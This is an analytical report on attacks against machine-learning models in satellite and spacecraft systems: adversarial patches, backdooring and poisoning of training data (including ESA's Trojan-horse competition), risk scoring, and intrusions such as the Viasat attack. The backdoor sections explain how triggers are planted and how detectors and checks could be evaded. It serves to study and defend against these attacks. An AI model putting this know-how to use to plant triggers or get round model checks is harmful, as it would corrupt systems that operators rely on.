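Attacks can also target the cloud detectors that decide which images a satellite keeps. *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) describes a cube with an array of exterior paints whose reflections would mislead the detector at the wavelengths that reveal clouds, while blending into the background in visible light. To make a satellite like Φ-Sat-1 discard a clear image, the attacker would need to bias the result for most of that image, which would be difficult with one painted object.

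### Printed patches since 2025

More recent work examines how a patch on a screen differs from the same patch in a photograph. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) explains that averaging and interpolation blend neighbouring colours, which smooths a patch's fine pattern and weakens the attack. Its patches use clusters of pixels to better withstand this blending, but the physical tests took place on the ground with screens and cardboard cut-outs.

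Woo and Lee digitally added patches to aerial images and tested a car detector whose average precision was 56% on clean images. Optimised patches cut this to between 6% and 11%, depending on their placement, and random patterns cut it to between 20% and 40%. The outdoor results in their paper come from the 2021 experiment in the street and the car park, so they are not a second field test.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) carried out the most careful recent study, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They measured which colours their printer could produce and used only those colours in the design. They also compared every optimised decal with an ordinary one of the same size. Most of the tests used simulated aerial images of three vehicles that had not been used to design the decals.

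Against one model that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel, a 2 m decal succeeded in 69% of cases when the camera was 19 to 30 m up and looking almost straight down. The success rate fell to 18% at 30 to 40 m, 7% at 40 to 50 m, and 4% at 50 to 63 m. Across all altitudes, the decal succeeded in 29% of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of the vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees. The time of day made much less difference.

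Shrestha and colleagues explain the effect of altitude with a simple ratio. If a design has R elements across, the printed decal is s metres wide and each pixel covers g metres of ground, then the number of elements that fall across one pixel is

ρ = Rg/s

The design was 256 elements across and was used on a 2 m decal. At 0.056 m per pixel, each pixel covered a width of about 7 elements. At 0.3 m per pixel, the resolution of the satellite images that RAND used, each pixel would cover a width of about 38 elements, and the whole design would become a blur about 7 pixels wide. A larger panel on a hangar roof or an airfield would lose less detail.

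Against models that draw a box around each vehicle, the optimised decal succeeded in only 3% to 7% of cases. An ordinary decal succeeded in 1% to 5%, so most of the apparent attack was the effect of putting something on the vehicle. An ordinary cargo marking caused an open-vocabulary model, which looks for whatever a text prompt describes, to miss about a third of the vehicles. For operators who want to direct satellites with written instructions, such accidental failures are probably a more pressing concern than optimised patches.

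For a physical test, the team stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that imitated the simulated altitudes. The attack failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures is (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5% when p is 13.3%. So the test rules out rates much above 13% for these models, but not the 12.1% that the simulation predicted. The team therefore can't tell from this test whether the decal stops working when printed, and they warn against applying the figure to full-size vehicles outdoors.

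The paper by Woo and Lee is also cited as independent support for a gap between the digital and physical effectiveness of attacks, but it adds less support than it seems to because its outdoor data come from the 2021 experiment.

Adversarial patches designed for a single image can be far more effective than general ones, which helps explain why pictures of them often look so impressive. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate digital patch to each of 24 images, it erased on average 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch itself. Their printable decal, which had to work for every vehicle and altitude, erased 3% in the same images. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so an attacker could in principle design a pattern for one parked aircraft and one pass, but would still have to predict the haze, the shadows and where the edges of the pixels would fall.

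None of these experiments involved photographing a patch from orbit. The drone and balcony tests show that printed patches can work at 40 to 60 m under favourable conditions, but not that they work at 500 km. However, a patch's effectiveness depends mainly on how many pixels the pattern fills, and that number grows as cameras keep getting sharper.

### Vision-based navigation near another spacecraft

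A spacecraft that approaches another to dock with it or inspect it needs to know the other's pose, which is its relative position in three directions and its rotation about three axes. This is easy to work out if the target carries known markers or a radio link. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025) reports that methods for other targets generally use a neural network to estimate the pose from a camera image, and that the difficulty of explaining these networks' estimates has held back their adoption.

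Small errors matter here because the guidance system acts on each estimate. If the network places the target two metres left of its true position, the spacecraft may steer past the target or into a solar panel.

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) used several versions of the fast gradient sign method to corrupt the camera images fed to a neural network that estimates relative position and orientation. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, working with ESA, describe a similar attack and a system to detect it. They simulated a spacecraft approaching Jason-1, a satellite that measured sea level, and altered the images too slightly for a person to see.

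The detector has two stages. The first uses SHAP to estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer. The second uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a model designed for sequences, to check how those contributions change from one image to the next. During a normal approach, they should change gradually as the target grows larger in the image. An attack can disturb this pattern even when the images look normal.

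The system detected attacks with 99.2% accuracy in simulation and 96.3% accuracy on images of scaled physical models taken with a real camera. But City St George's, University of London does not give a false-alarm rate. If the system wrongly flagged 3.7% of normal images, a spacecraft that used 1,000 images during its approach would get about 37 false alarms. It would never arrive if it aborted at each one, but ignoring isolated alarms would give an attacker more opportunity to interfere.

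The published account also doesn't include an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could look for changes that mislead the pose network while keeping the SHAP pattern smooth. This is harder than misleading the network alone, but the detector's high accuracy against the original attack is little evidence of how much harder.

An attacker would first need a way to alter the images. The demonstrations change the data after the camera has recorded them, which would require access to the spacecraft's computer or a compromised component. Painting a pattern on the target would avoid the need for that access. A camera tens of metres away can resolve details a few centimetres across, so blur would protect it much less than it protects a satellite from patches on the ground. Thummala and colleagues suggest a comparable attack, plausible but still hypothetical, in which someone alters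 the visual markers on a platform where a rocket lands at sea.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training process. At each step, engineers compute the most harmful change to every training image and then adjust the weights so that the model still gives the right answer. In symbols, they look for the weights that

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over d of L(f(x + d; θ), t) ]

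This training takes much more computing than ordinary training. If engineers search for each harmful change in ten steps, they need about eleven gradient calculations for every one in ordinary training. They can train the model on the ground, though, and the finished model needs no more power in orbit than an ordinarily trained model of the same size.

The toy detector shows how training a model to resist attacks can reduce its accuracy. An attacker with limit e can shift the detector's score by at most e times the sum of the sizes of the weights, which is 0.02 × 100 = 2.0, so any image with a score between −2.0 and 2.0 is vulnerable. Doubling all the weights doesn't help, because it doubles the possible shift as well as the scores. The training has to reduce the weights on pixels that carry only weak evidence and rely on the strongest. If that weak evidence helped in ordinary images, the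 detector will make more mistakes when nobody is attacking it. It is hard to say how large this loss would be for an operational satellite model, especially since a small onboard model has less capacity to learn both to classify ordinary images and to resist attacks.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of image changes used in training. A model that resists faint noise may still fail when somebody puts a bright patch on a roof, so Woo and Lee recommend training with realistic patches in realistic places. *ARMOR* (2026) does similar work for a detector that finds cars in overhead views of a street. It tests the detector against patches made without knowledge of the defence and against patches made to defeat it. The second test is the one that matters for a military system, because a capable opponent will try to learn how the defence works.

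Detection adds a check at the time of use without changing the original model, so it directly affects accuracy only if a false alarm discards a good answer. But the check uses power in orbit. SHAP normally requires many extra calculations for each image, and the second network adds more. *FPGA-Enabled Machine Learning Applications in Earth Observation* (2025), a review of models that run on reprogrammable chips, finds that 43% of them need more than 5 watts. A small satellite may not have enough power to run a second model that checks the first.

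Software can look for adversarial patches because they occupy one small area and often contain sharp, unnatural patterns. It can then smooth or paint over that area before the main model processes the image. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that printable decals will be harder to find this way because the design process removes most of the decals' fine detail, but they didn't test any defences.

Comparing images from several sensors, which also exposes decoys, is probably the best protection for images that analysts process on the ground. Coloured ink that misleads an optical model will not normally affect a radar image. Extra colour bands in the same camera give weaker protection, because the paint in the cloud-detector attack was tuned for several bands at once. A second photograph from another angle could also help a good deal, because the simulated decal quickly lost its effect as the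 view became more slanted.

This requires either another instrument, which may be too heavy for the spacecraft, or waiting for another satellite, which may take too long in a crisis. Spacecraft navigation is particularly exposed because most pose-estimation networks use only visible-light images, and few researchers have tried combining these with data from other sensors, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2023).

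### Attacking a model without access to it

Most of the successful attacks above assume that the attacker has the model. An attacker without it has to rely on transfer, the chance that an attack designed on a substitute model also works on the real one. This can happen because models trained on similar images for the same task often rely on similar features.

The toy detector shows how closely the substitute must match the real model. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the real ones for a share q of the pixels. The attacker's changes push the score in the intended direction at those pixels and in the opposite direction at the rest. The altered image file then adds 2.0 × (2q − 1) to the score and flips the answer if q is above 62.5%. The 3 m panel at 0.3 m per pixel can add only 1.0 × (2q − 1), so q must be above 75%. An attack that barely works on the model it was designed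 for will therefore tend to fail on another.

Shrestha and colleagues measured transfer between two models, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, that share part of their structure. The table gives the success rate in percentage points after subtracting the effect of an ordinary decal.

| Decal designed for | Success on ConvNeXt-T | Success on Swin-T |
|---|---:|---:|
| ConvNeXt-T | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| Swin-T | 6.0 | 5.6 |

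Each decal worked better than the other against the model it was designed for, but both also had some effect on the other model. ConvNeXt-T was the easier target, and the decal designed for Swin-T worked slightly better on it than on Swin-T itself. The team made only one run for each model, so these small differences may not be repeatable. Earlier studies reviewed by Du and colleagues also found that patches designed for one detector transferred well to some others but badly even to a newer version of the same detector.

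An attacker who cannot test on the real model can still succeed, but can't know in advance whether the attack will work. A state could rehearse part of the attack by laying out a pattern on its own territory, buying a commercial satellite image of it, and checking whether the pattern is still intact despite the image's limited resolution and the effects of the atmosphere. It could then run that image through every public detector it can find. The rehearsal may be quite informative if the opponent has adapted one of those detectors, but will be much less so if the opponent uses a classified model and has analysts look at the same pictures.

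This uncertainty matters more to an army that must hide a particular missile launcher than to one that wants its trucks undercounted. Hartnett and colleagues note that cheap ways to hide or fake a vehicle already exist, and argue that an adversarial patch is worth using only if it works better than they do. Keeping the launcher under a roof is probably still safer than relying on a patch.

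## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can access the training data or the model file can alter the model itself, which decoys and adversarial patches do not do. The attacker can make this change months before needing its effect.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data, but they can also tamper with the training procedure or edit the weights directly, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020). A lot of data poisoning involves no trigger and may simply make a model less accurate.

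### What a backdoor does

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) separates backdoors from targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to misread one particular image. A backdoor works on any image that carries the trigger. In the notation of the earlier sections, and following the definition in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), a model with backdoored weights θ′ satisfies

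f(x; θ′) = y and f(B(x); θ′) = t

for every ordinary image x with correct label y. B is the operation that adds the trigger, and t is the answer the attacker wants. The first equation makes backdoors hard to find, because engineers test a model on ordinary images and it passes.

One of the earliest attacks, BadNets, pasted a white square over part of some training images and gave those images a label chosen by the attacker. Training fits the model's weights to any regularity in the examples, including this one. If every training image of a missile launcher with a white square on it were labelled "lorry", the model would learn to classify such launchers as lorries.

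Object detectors, which find and label several objects in one image, give an attacker more options. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a trigger can change an object's label, remove the object from the results, or add one that isn't there. *BadDet+* (2026) argues that earlier attacks that changed labels or removed objects had limited practical effect, and presents a stronger one.

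A backdoor could avoid the main weakness of adversarial patches, whose fine patterns blur at a distance. The attacker chooses the pattern before the model is trained to respond to it, so it could be a plain shape large enough for the camera to resolve.

The published tests on overhead images don't show whether this would work from orbit, because the researchers put the trigger into the image file. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) reviews an early test in which researchers poisoned a public set of land-use images and trained a standard classifier on it. In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) used four public data sets to plant backdoors in models that label a whole scene and models that label each pixel. They removed the fine detail from the trigger so that the poisoned images looked normal, and still report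 high success rates.

### How poisoning moves an alarm

A simple temperature alarm shows how poisoning works without a trigger. The alarm sounds when a reading is more than three standard deviations above the mean of its training data. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 1, so the alarm sounds above 23.

An attacker then makes 10% of the next training set false readings of 22.9. None of them sounds the alarm. The rest of the set is normal, so retraining gives

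new mean = 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 22.9 = 20.29

new variance = 0.9 × 1² + 0.9 × 0.1 × (22.9 − 20)² ≈ 1.66

The new standard deviation is about 1.29 and the new limit is about 24.2, so a component that overheats to 24 no longer triggers the alarm.

The attacker can repeat this at the next retraining. If each new training set again consists of 90% normal readings and 10% false ones set 0.1 below the current limit, the limit rises to about 25.0 and then to about 25.8. If only 5% of the readings are false, the limit can never rise above about 24.2, no matter how often he repeats the attack. This is because at most a tenth of any set of readings can lie three or more standard deviations above the set's mean. If the attacker supplies less than a tenth, his readings eventually stop raising the limit above their own value. An operator therefore gains considerable protection by limiting the share of the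 training data that any one source can supply.

An engineer who compared the old temperature limit with the new one would notice this attack immediately. But a learned model of telemetry may have millions of weights, none of which is a temperature limit he could read.

### From public images to retraining in flight

Engineers often start training a satellite model on data they did not collect, as they did with Φ-Sat-1's cloud detector. Official archives are probably fairly safe, but engineers also download data sets that strangers have assembled and labelled. *CBV* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a poisoned data set in a public repository and waits for someone to use it. The attacker does not need to know anything about the victim's model. The attack is "clean-label", meaning that every label is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal it. It targets models that take both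 images and text, as Gemma 3 does.

Engineers may also start from pretrained weights, which someone else has already fitted to a large data set, and fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller set of their own. A backdoor in the original weights may survive fine-tuning. Thummala and colleagues add that spacecraft developers buy many components ready-made and often cannot see inside them. If such a component contains a model, the buyer may not know how the supplier trained it or what data the supplier used.

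Most satellites receive their models before launch, so an attacker can work entirely on the ground, without sending the spacecraft a command. Thummala and colleagues tested what they call a poisoning attack on a model of this kind, though it did not alter the training data. They trained a program to predict changes in velocity from sensor readings taken on a suborbital flight. Malware then raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and retrained the program. Its error rose to as much as 8.8 × 10²⁵, which anyone who ran the model once would notice. The original program also had an error of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ when its designers set the learning rate to 0.5, so the experiment mainly shows that an excessive learning rate ruins training.

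Retraining a model after launch gives an attacker new chances to corrupt its training data. With an image model, the attacker could alter the downlinked pictures or the labels people give them. Telemetry models need regular retraining because the spacecraft ages and its mission changes. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, note that an attacker could spoof telemetry, alter it in transit or change the copy stored on a server, which would usually require a break-in.

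Some researchers want satellites to train a shared model in orbit through federated learning. Each satellite trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends only its changes to the weights to a central computer, which averages them. *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) warns that a compromised satellite could send a poisoned change. Averaging alone offers little protection, because a compromised satellite in a group of ten can multiply its change by ten to offset the averaging. An inspector would also be unable to examine the training images, because they never leave the satellites.

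### ESA's Trojan-horse competition

A public competition that ESA held from May to August 2025 is the best test of whether engineers could find a backdoor in a spacecraft model. In *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the competition and what the 217 teams achieved.

The models forecast telemetry using a design called N-HiTS. ESA's operations centre is developing forecasting software based on the same design and may put it into service. The organisers took 14 years of readings from three channels of a real ESA mission, averaged them over ten-minute intervals and trained a clean model with about 12.7 million weights. The model uses the past 400 readings from each channel to predict the next 400, which cover nearly three days.

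They then made 45 copies and fine-tuned each one separately:

1. They took the last tenth of the data and split it into three equal segments.
2. They left the first segment clean, so that the model would not forget its normal behaviour.
3. In the second, they added the same short pattern to the readings again and again at regular intervals. The pattern was 75 readings long, or about half a day.
4. They fine-tuned the model on these two segments and used the third, which they had also poisoned, to check that the backdoor worked.

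Because the pattern kept coming back, the model learned to predict another copy whenever it saw one. If T is the trigger, f_c the clean model and f_p the poisoned one, then

f_p(X) ≈ f_c(X) and f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T

An attacker who knew what a particular manoeuvre looks like in telemetry could use that pattern as the trigger, making the model forecast the manoeuvre over and over. Kotowski and colleagues warn that in the worst case this could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode, in which it shuts down all but essential systems and waits for instructions.

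The attack was harder than the organisers make it sound when they stress that they poisoned only a thirtieth of the original data. That thirtieth was half of the data used for fine-tuning, and it covered more than five months of a 14-year telemetry record, with a false pattern roughly every three days. An attacker with brief access to one server might not manage that, and might do better to alter the model file.

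Entrants received the clean data, the clean model and the 45 suspect models, and had to reconstruct each trigger's 225 values (75 readings in each of three channels). They knew the trigger's length and that the suspect model would repeat it. The score was the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range, so a perfect reconstruction scored zero.

| Entry | Score |
|---|---:|
| Every trigger left blank | 0.173 |
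| Organisers' own method | 0.150 |
| Eleventh place, whose published method many teams copied | 0.095 |
| Second place | 0.051 |
| First place | 0.044 |

A blank entry scored fairly well because most triggers affected only one or two channels, and half the teams did no better. The winning entry had about three quarters less error than a blank one and closely recovered most of the trigger shapes.

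The winning method first tried 35 simple shapes, such as waves and steps, and adjusted the most promising one. It then used the model's own response to improve the guess. For a guess d, it calculated

G(d) = f_p(X + d) − f_p(X)

which is the change that the guess produces in the forecast. For the true trigger, G(T) ≈ T, so replacing a rough guess with the model's response to it can bring the guess closer to the truth. The full search took about 13 hours for the 45 models. The runner-up's took about one hour, so computing time is unlikely to stop anyone from inspecting a single model of this size before launch.

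A real inspector would have a much harder job. He would not know whether the model had a trigger, or how long it was. He might have no clean version for comparison, especially if a contractor had supplied the model. The attacker could also choose a backdoor that doesn't repeat its trigger. For example, the model could forecast normal temperatures whenever a certain pattern appeared, which would hide a fault and make the winner's last step useless. Kotowski and colleagues accept that the winning methods would not scale well to unknown trigger lengths, varying delays and more complicated responses.

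The competition also provides little evidence about false alarms, because only one of the 45 models had no backdoor. The top three teams correctly left its entry blank, but the runner-up did so by hand after the search repeatedly failed to settle on an answer. An operator with hundreds of clean models and perhaps one bad one would need to know how often the search reports a trigger in a clean model. The search might also find a harmless pattern, such as a new sequence of commands and the spacecraft's normal response to it, which an engineer would have to distinguish from an attack.

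A strange trigger found before launch is a good reason to delay, but a search that finds nothing is only modest reassurance. The search covers only the version of the model tested, so the operator would have to repeat it after every retraining.

### The Ben-Gurion risk scores

Shigol and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University rank poisoning as the most common serious threat to machine learning on satellites. Their February 2026 assessment scores attacks from 0 to 10 in five use cases, each taken from a published study. One variant of poisoning was among the top five attacks in four cases, with an average score of 8.42. One variant of evasion (the use of adversarial inputs) was among the top five in two cases, with an average of 7.99.

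The difference between these two averages means very little because they cover different sets of cases. Evasion could score lower only because it made the top five in cases where every attack scored low. Each average also covers just one variant of poisoning or evasion. In both variants, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can test it repeatedly and see its decisions. A jammer might be able to do this to a radio by blocking channels and watching which ones it switches to. It is much harder to do to a telemetry model whose inputs and outputs stay inside a control centre.

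The scores come from a general method called FRAME, which Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, developed for machine-learning systems of any kind. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire about how easily a given attacker could reach it and how much harm each kind of failure would do. FRAME multiplies the relevant answers to get a feasibility score F for each attack and looks up the success rate R of similar attacks in published research. It then calculates

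L = F′ × R

score = 10 × L × I, up to a maximum of 10

where F′ is F after rescaling, L is the likelihood of success and I is the impact. If an attack can be either digital or physical, FRAME works out L for each and combines them.

For satellites, Shigol and colleagues added weights for how exposed a system is. The user segment gets 1.0, the ground segment 0.7, a satellite's payload 0.4 and its bus 0.1. LEO gets 1.0, MEO 0.8 and GEO 0.7. Private and research operators get 0.8, commercial ones 0.5 and governments 0.2. They describe these as heuristic values for comparison, not measured probabilities. Some are questionable. For example, the 0.2 for governments is a poor fit for JPSS-2, an American government weather satellite that sends its data down without authentication.

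Integrity attacks such as poisoning remained the top threat when other weights were tried. But both alternatives described change the weights for orbits. A satellite's orbit is the same whichever attack it faces, so changing that weight is unlikely to alter the order of the attacks much, and the test is weak evidence that the weights are right.

The rescaling of F creates a bigger problem. FRAME takes the logarithm of each attack's feasibility and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on a system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. The easiest attack on a very secure satellite therefore gets the same score as the easiest attack on an unprotected one. A weight that applied equally to every attack on a system would largely cancel out. Shigol and colleagues report that changing the weights did shift the scores, but they don't give the adapted formula, so readers can't tell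 how much the weights matter.

The original method also relies heavily on ChatGPT, which rewords the questionnaire to suit each system and extracted the success rates from the published papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of these records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 out of 1 on average. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, so the success rates are probably too high even where ChatGPT extracted them correctly. The printed formula for impact also seems to contain a mistake, because it gives a lower impact when the harm is more severe, the opposite of what Shapira and colleagues describe in the text.

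Even if all of this were sound, the paper's abstract would still conflict with its results. The abstract calls anti-jamming control and telemetry-based fault detection especially vulnerable, but the heatmap appears to give those two cases the lowest scores for attacks on integrity.

| Use case | Integrity score | Singled out in the abstract |
|---|---:|---|
| Beam control in GEO | 9.03 | No |
| Frequency allocation | 8.93 | No |
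| Detecting interference from the ground | 8.34 | No |
| Telemetry fault detection | 7.23 | Yes |
| Anti-jamming in LEO | 6.97 | Yes |

Among the cases with an availability score in the heatmap, these two also score lowest. Shigol and colleagues may have been considering the consequences of failure, but the score already includes impact. The frequency-allocation case has a smaller inconsistency. The text describes an onboard model, but the heatmap labels it as ground-based, which would change its weight from 0.4 to 0.7.

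The scores are best read as structured expert opinion rather than attack rates, so they are not a sound basis for deciding that one satellite is safer than another. The broader conclusion that operators should protect retraining first is reasonable, but the number of people and computers that handle the data supports it just as well.

### Checking data, updates and models

A provenance check establishes where data came from and whether anyone has changed them since. Engineers can compute a short digital fingerprint of a data set and compare it with the one the publisher provides. This catches tampering after publication but not poisoning by the publisher, as in the scenario from *CBV*.

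*Decentralized Trust for Space AI* (2025) proposes a shared, tamper-resistant record of every model update that satellites from different companies contribute. The design has been tested only in simulation. The record would help investigators trace a bad update to its source, but that source may be a compromised satellite whose owner is unaware of the compromise.

Operators can also filter the training data, though a careful attacker will keep false readings within the filter's limits. In the temperature example, the old limit of 23 would have let every false reading through. A more robust limit would use the median and the typical distance from it, scaled to match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The same 10% of false readings would then raise the limit to only about 23.6, and making them more extreme would not raise it further.

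Federated learning can use a similar defence by ignoring updates that differ greatly from the rest. This is harder with satellites, because a satellite that has been out of contact sends an update based on an old version of the model, which also looks unusual. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) lists among the field's open problems how to distinguish these stale updates from hostile ones within a satellite's computing limits.

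Signed updates protect the last step, because the satellite rejects any model file that fails the authentication check. But they don't protect against a model that the operator unknowingly trained on poisoned data and then signed.

*On-Orbit Space AI* recommends giving every update a version number, trying it on a few satellites first and keeping the ability to roll back. This works well against ordinary faults and stops one bad file from reaching a whole constellation at once. But a backdoor could easily pass the trial, because its trigger may not appear until the attacker chooses. Rollback also requires the operator to know the last clean version. If someone had poisoned the temperature alarm three times, going back one version would restore a limit of 25.0, not the original 23.

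Trigger searches are least developed for object detectors, where they would matter most for military intelligence. Many assume that a model gives one label per image, which is not true of detectors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports that, of two methods designed for detectors, one fails if the trigger isn't tied to particular types of object and the other works only on certain detector designs.

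An operator can weaken a backdoor without finding it. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of trusted data greatly reduced the effect of backdoors in a range of models, even when the defender knew nothing about the poisoning method. The tests date from 2020, and newer backdoors may survive fine-tuning better. A new satellite also has little trusted data from its own sensors, so its operator may have to wait until after launch to fine-tune the model properly.

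Shigol and colleagues suggest comparing the satellite's outputs with those of a model on the ground. The ground model must have different training data, or at least different weights, because two copies of a backdoored model will give the same wrong answer. They also recommend simple fixed rules as a fallback. For the temperature alarm, the manufacturer could set a second limit before launch, which no retraining could change.

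## Cyberattack on the systems around the model

An intruder who controls the computer that runs a model can edit the model's weights or alter its output, without having to craft deceptive inputs. This takes ordinary hacking skill and little knowledge of machine learning, so many more people could do it than could design an adversarial patch. The public record of such intrusions is also much longer, although almost all of it concerns offices, websites and ground networks.

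### What an intruder can change

Besides a model's input, weights and output, an intruder may be able to change its threshold, the score above which the software reports something. Suppose a ship detector scores each object in an image between 0 and 1, and the software reports a ship if the score is above 0.5. An intruder who raises the threshold to 0.999 hides nearly every ship without changing the weights.

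An intruder who can edit the model file has a much easier task than an outsider, as the toy aircraft detector from the discussion of adversarial inputs shows. To make the detector report an aircraft on an empty runway, the outsider had to alter thousands of pixels slightly or cover more than 50 of them with a panel. The intruder can add 0.6 to one constant in the file, which raises the runway's score from −0.5 to 0.1. But the detector will then report aircraft on many other empty runways, and an analyst would soon notice. To stay hidden, the intruder would have to plant a backdoor or change only selected outputs.

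| What the intruder changes | Where he needs access | What could expose the change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Storage or network between sensor and model | A copy of the data from another station |
| Weights | Model file or update channel | Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's |
| Threshold | Settings of the program that runs the model | Test images with known answers |
| Output | Program or network that delivers the results | Running the model elsewhere on the same images |

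All these checks require at least one computer that the operator can still trust. An intruder who controls the satellite's onboard computer can make it return the expected fingerprint while it runs a different file. Rerunning the model on the ground also requires the original image, which a satellite like Φ-Sat-1 may already have discarded.

The ground network is usually the easiest part of a satellite system to break into. The World Economic Forum's *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security* (2025) describes the ground segment as especially vulnerable because operators often build it from conventional IT systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Just Spies and Saboteurs* reports on campaigns against the space sector identified over a year by Space ISAC, the sector's information-sharing body. Even the more sophisticated ones began with phishing, which is a message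 that tricks an employee into revealing a password or opening a harmful file.

Space companies don't seem much worse protected than other businesses. *Cybersécurité : les inquiétantes vulnérabilités du secteur spatial français* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports a survey in which 170 French space companies averaged 705 out of 1,000 for security, compared with 725 for companies in all sectors. The gap was wider on the score for known software flaws left exposed (647 compared with 714). The survey measured only what is visible from the internet, so it gives little information about the networks that control satellites.

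The update channel is a more valuable target because one file can reach a whole fleet. Digital signatures stop an outsider with a transmitter from sending a false update, but an intruder inside the control centre may be able to get a malicious file signed along with the genuine ones. A fault in a central system can spread widely. In July 2025, an accidental software failure at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut off millions of users around the world, according to the World Economic Forum.

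### How the Viasat attack worked

The best-documented attack on a satellite network began on 24 February 2022, around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its target was KA-SAT, a geostationary satellite that provides internet access in Europe and belongs to the American company Viasat. Western governments later blamed Russia. Journal du Net traces the entry to a badly configured VPN, a system that lets staff connect to an internal network from outside. Viasat described the rest in an account it published that March:

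1. The intruders reached the trusted part of the network that Viasat used for management.
2. They moved from there to the part that controlled customers' modems.
3. They sent management commands to a large number of modems at once. These were legitimate commands, of a kind the network's own staff could send.
4. The commands overwrote essential data in the modems' memory, and the modems could no longer connect.

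According to the World Economic Forum, the attack disrupted over 40,000 terminals. The Ukrainian army was the apparent target, but thousands of private customers elsewhere in Europe also lost their connections, and a German company lost remote contact with its wind turbines. Viasat found no evidence that the intruders had compromised the satellite.

Authenticating the radio link would not have stopped the attack on KA-SAT's modems, because the commands came from the system that was supposed to send them. The attack did not involve machine learning, but a network that can overwrite the memory of tens of thousands of modems could also send them a new model. The modems failed visibly and all at once, so their owners knew within hours that something was wrong. If the modems had used a model to choose radio channels, for example, replacing it with a slightly worse one might have gone unnoticed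 for weeks.

*Hacking the Cosmos*, a study from ETH Zurich, reports that attackers on both sides of the war went on to target the space sector. Learning who was responsible for an attack can take years. The Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, a hacker group, did not admit until August 2025 that it had attacked the Russian satellite operator Dozor-Teleport in 2023, according to Via Satellite's *10 Defining Moments in Cybersecurity and Space in 2025*.

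### OPS-SAT and flaws in satellite firmware

The closest example to an attack on a model in orbit comes from research on OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite built for testing new software. Fayyaz, Yang and El-Khatib (2026), in *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats*, describe a simulated attack on the satellite's camera. Programs often rely on separate files, called libraries, for common tasks. The researchers made the camera program load a malicious library in place of the genuine one, and the program then delivered images they had chosen instead of photographs.

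As with a spoofed sensor, authenticating the downlink would not expose the false images. Fayyaz and colleagues treat the experiment as proof that an attacker with few resources could threaten a small satellite. They also note that the experiment left open whether the malicious library would be created on the satellite or on the ground, which makes it hard to judge how realistic the attack is.

ESA also allowed a team from Thales, a French defence company, to attack OPS-SAT in an exercise that Thales presented in April 2023. The team used ordinary access rights to get into the satellite's software, then exploited several flaws to run its own code. Thales said it could alter the camera's images and mask chosen places in them while hiding its activity from ESA. The exercise is strong evidence of what an intruder can do once inside, but weaker evidence that an outsider could get in, because ESA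 had designed OPS-SAT to run other people's experiments and few operational satellites give outsiders such access.

Willbold and colleagues (2023) examined the firmware (the basic software built into a device) of three small satellites, including OPS-SAT, and found serious flaws. *Temporal and Multimodal Deep Learning for Cyberattack Detection in LEO Satellite Systems* (Stein, Francia and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as a demonstration of practical weaknesses in firmware and the interfaces that receive commands. Three research satellites are a small sample, and developers of military satellites rarely let outsiders inspect their code.

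A flaw in a shared component could affect more than one spacecraft. CYSAT, which runs conferences on space cybersecurity, has reported a flaw in one satellite radio that put 28 missions at risk. It also reported that a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a spacecraft, did not use a real cryptographic signature to check its firmware. An attacker may therefore not need a secret key to install altered firmware. Neither flaw is evidence that an attacker has reached a satellite, because the attacker would still need a way to send it data.

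### What the 407 operations of 2025 were

In *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, ETH Zurich researcher Clémence Poirier (2026) counted 407 cyber operations against the space sector that year, using cybercriminal forums, hundreds of Telegram channels and other open sources. None affected a satellite in orbit, according to Maldonado (2026), in *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite*.

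Many of the 407 operations were probably minor. An earlier ETH Zurich count covered 237 operations, and The Jerusalem Post reported that 71% of them were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until visitors can't reach it. Another 7% were sales of access to a company's systems, 5% were data leaks and only 3% were intrusions. If the same shares applied to 2025, about 290 of the 407 would be denial-of-service attacks and about 12 would be intrusions. This estimate is rough because the two counts cover different periods and probably different attackers.

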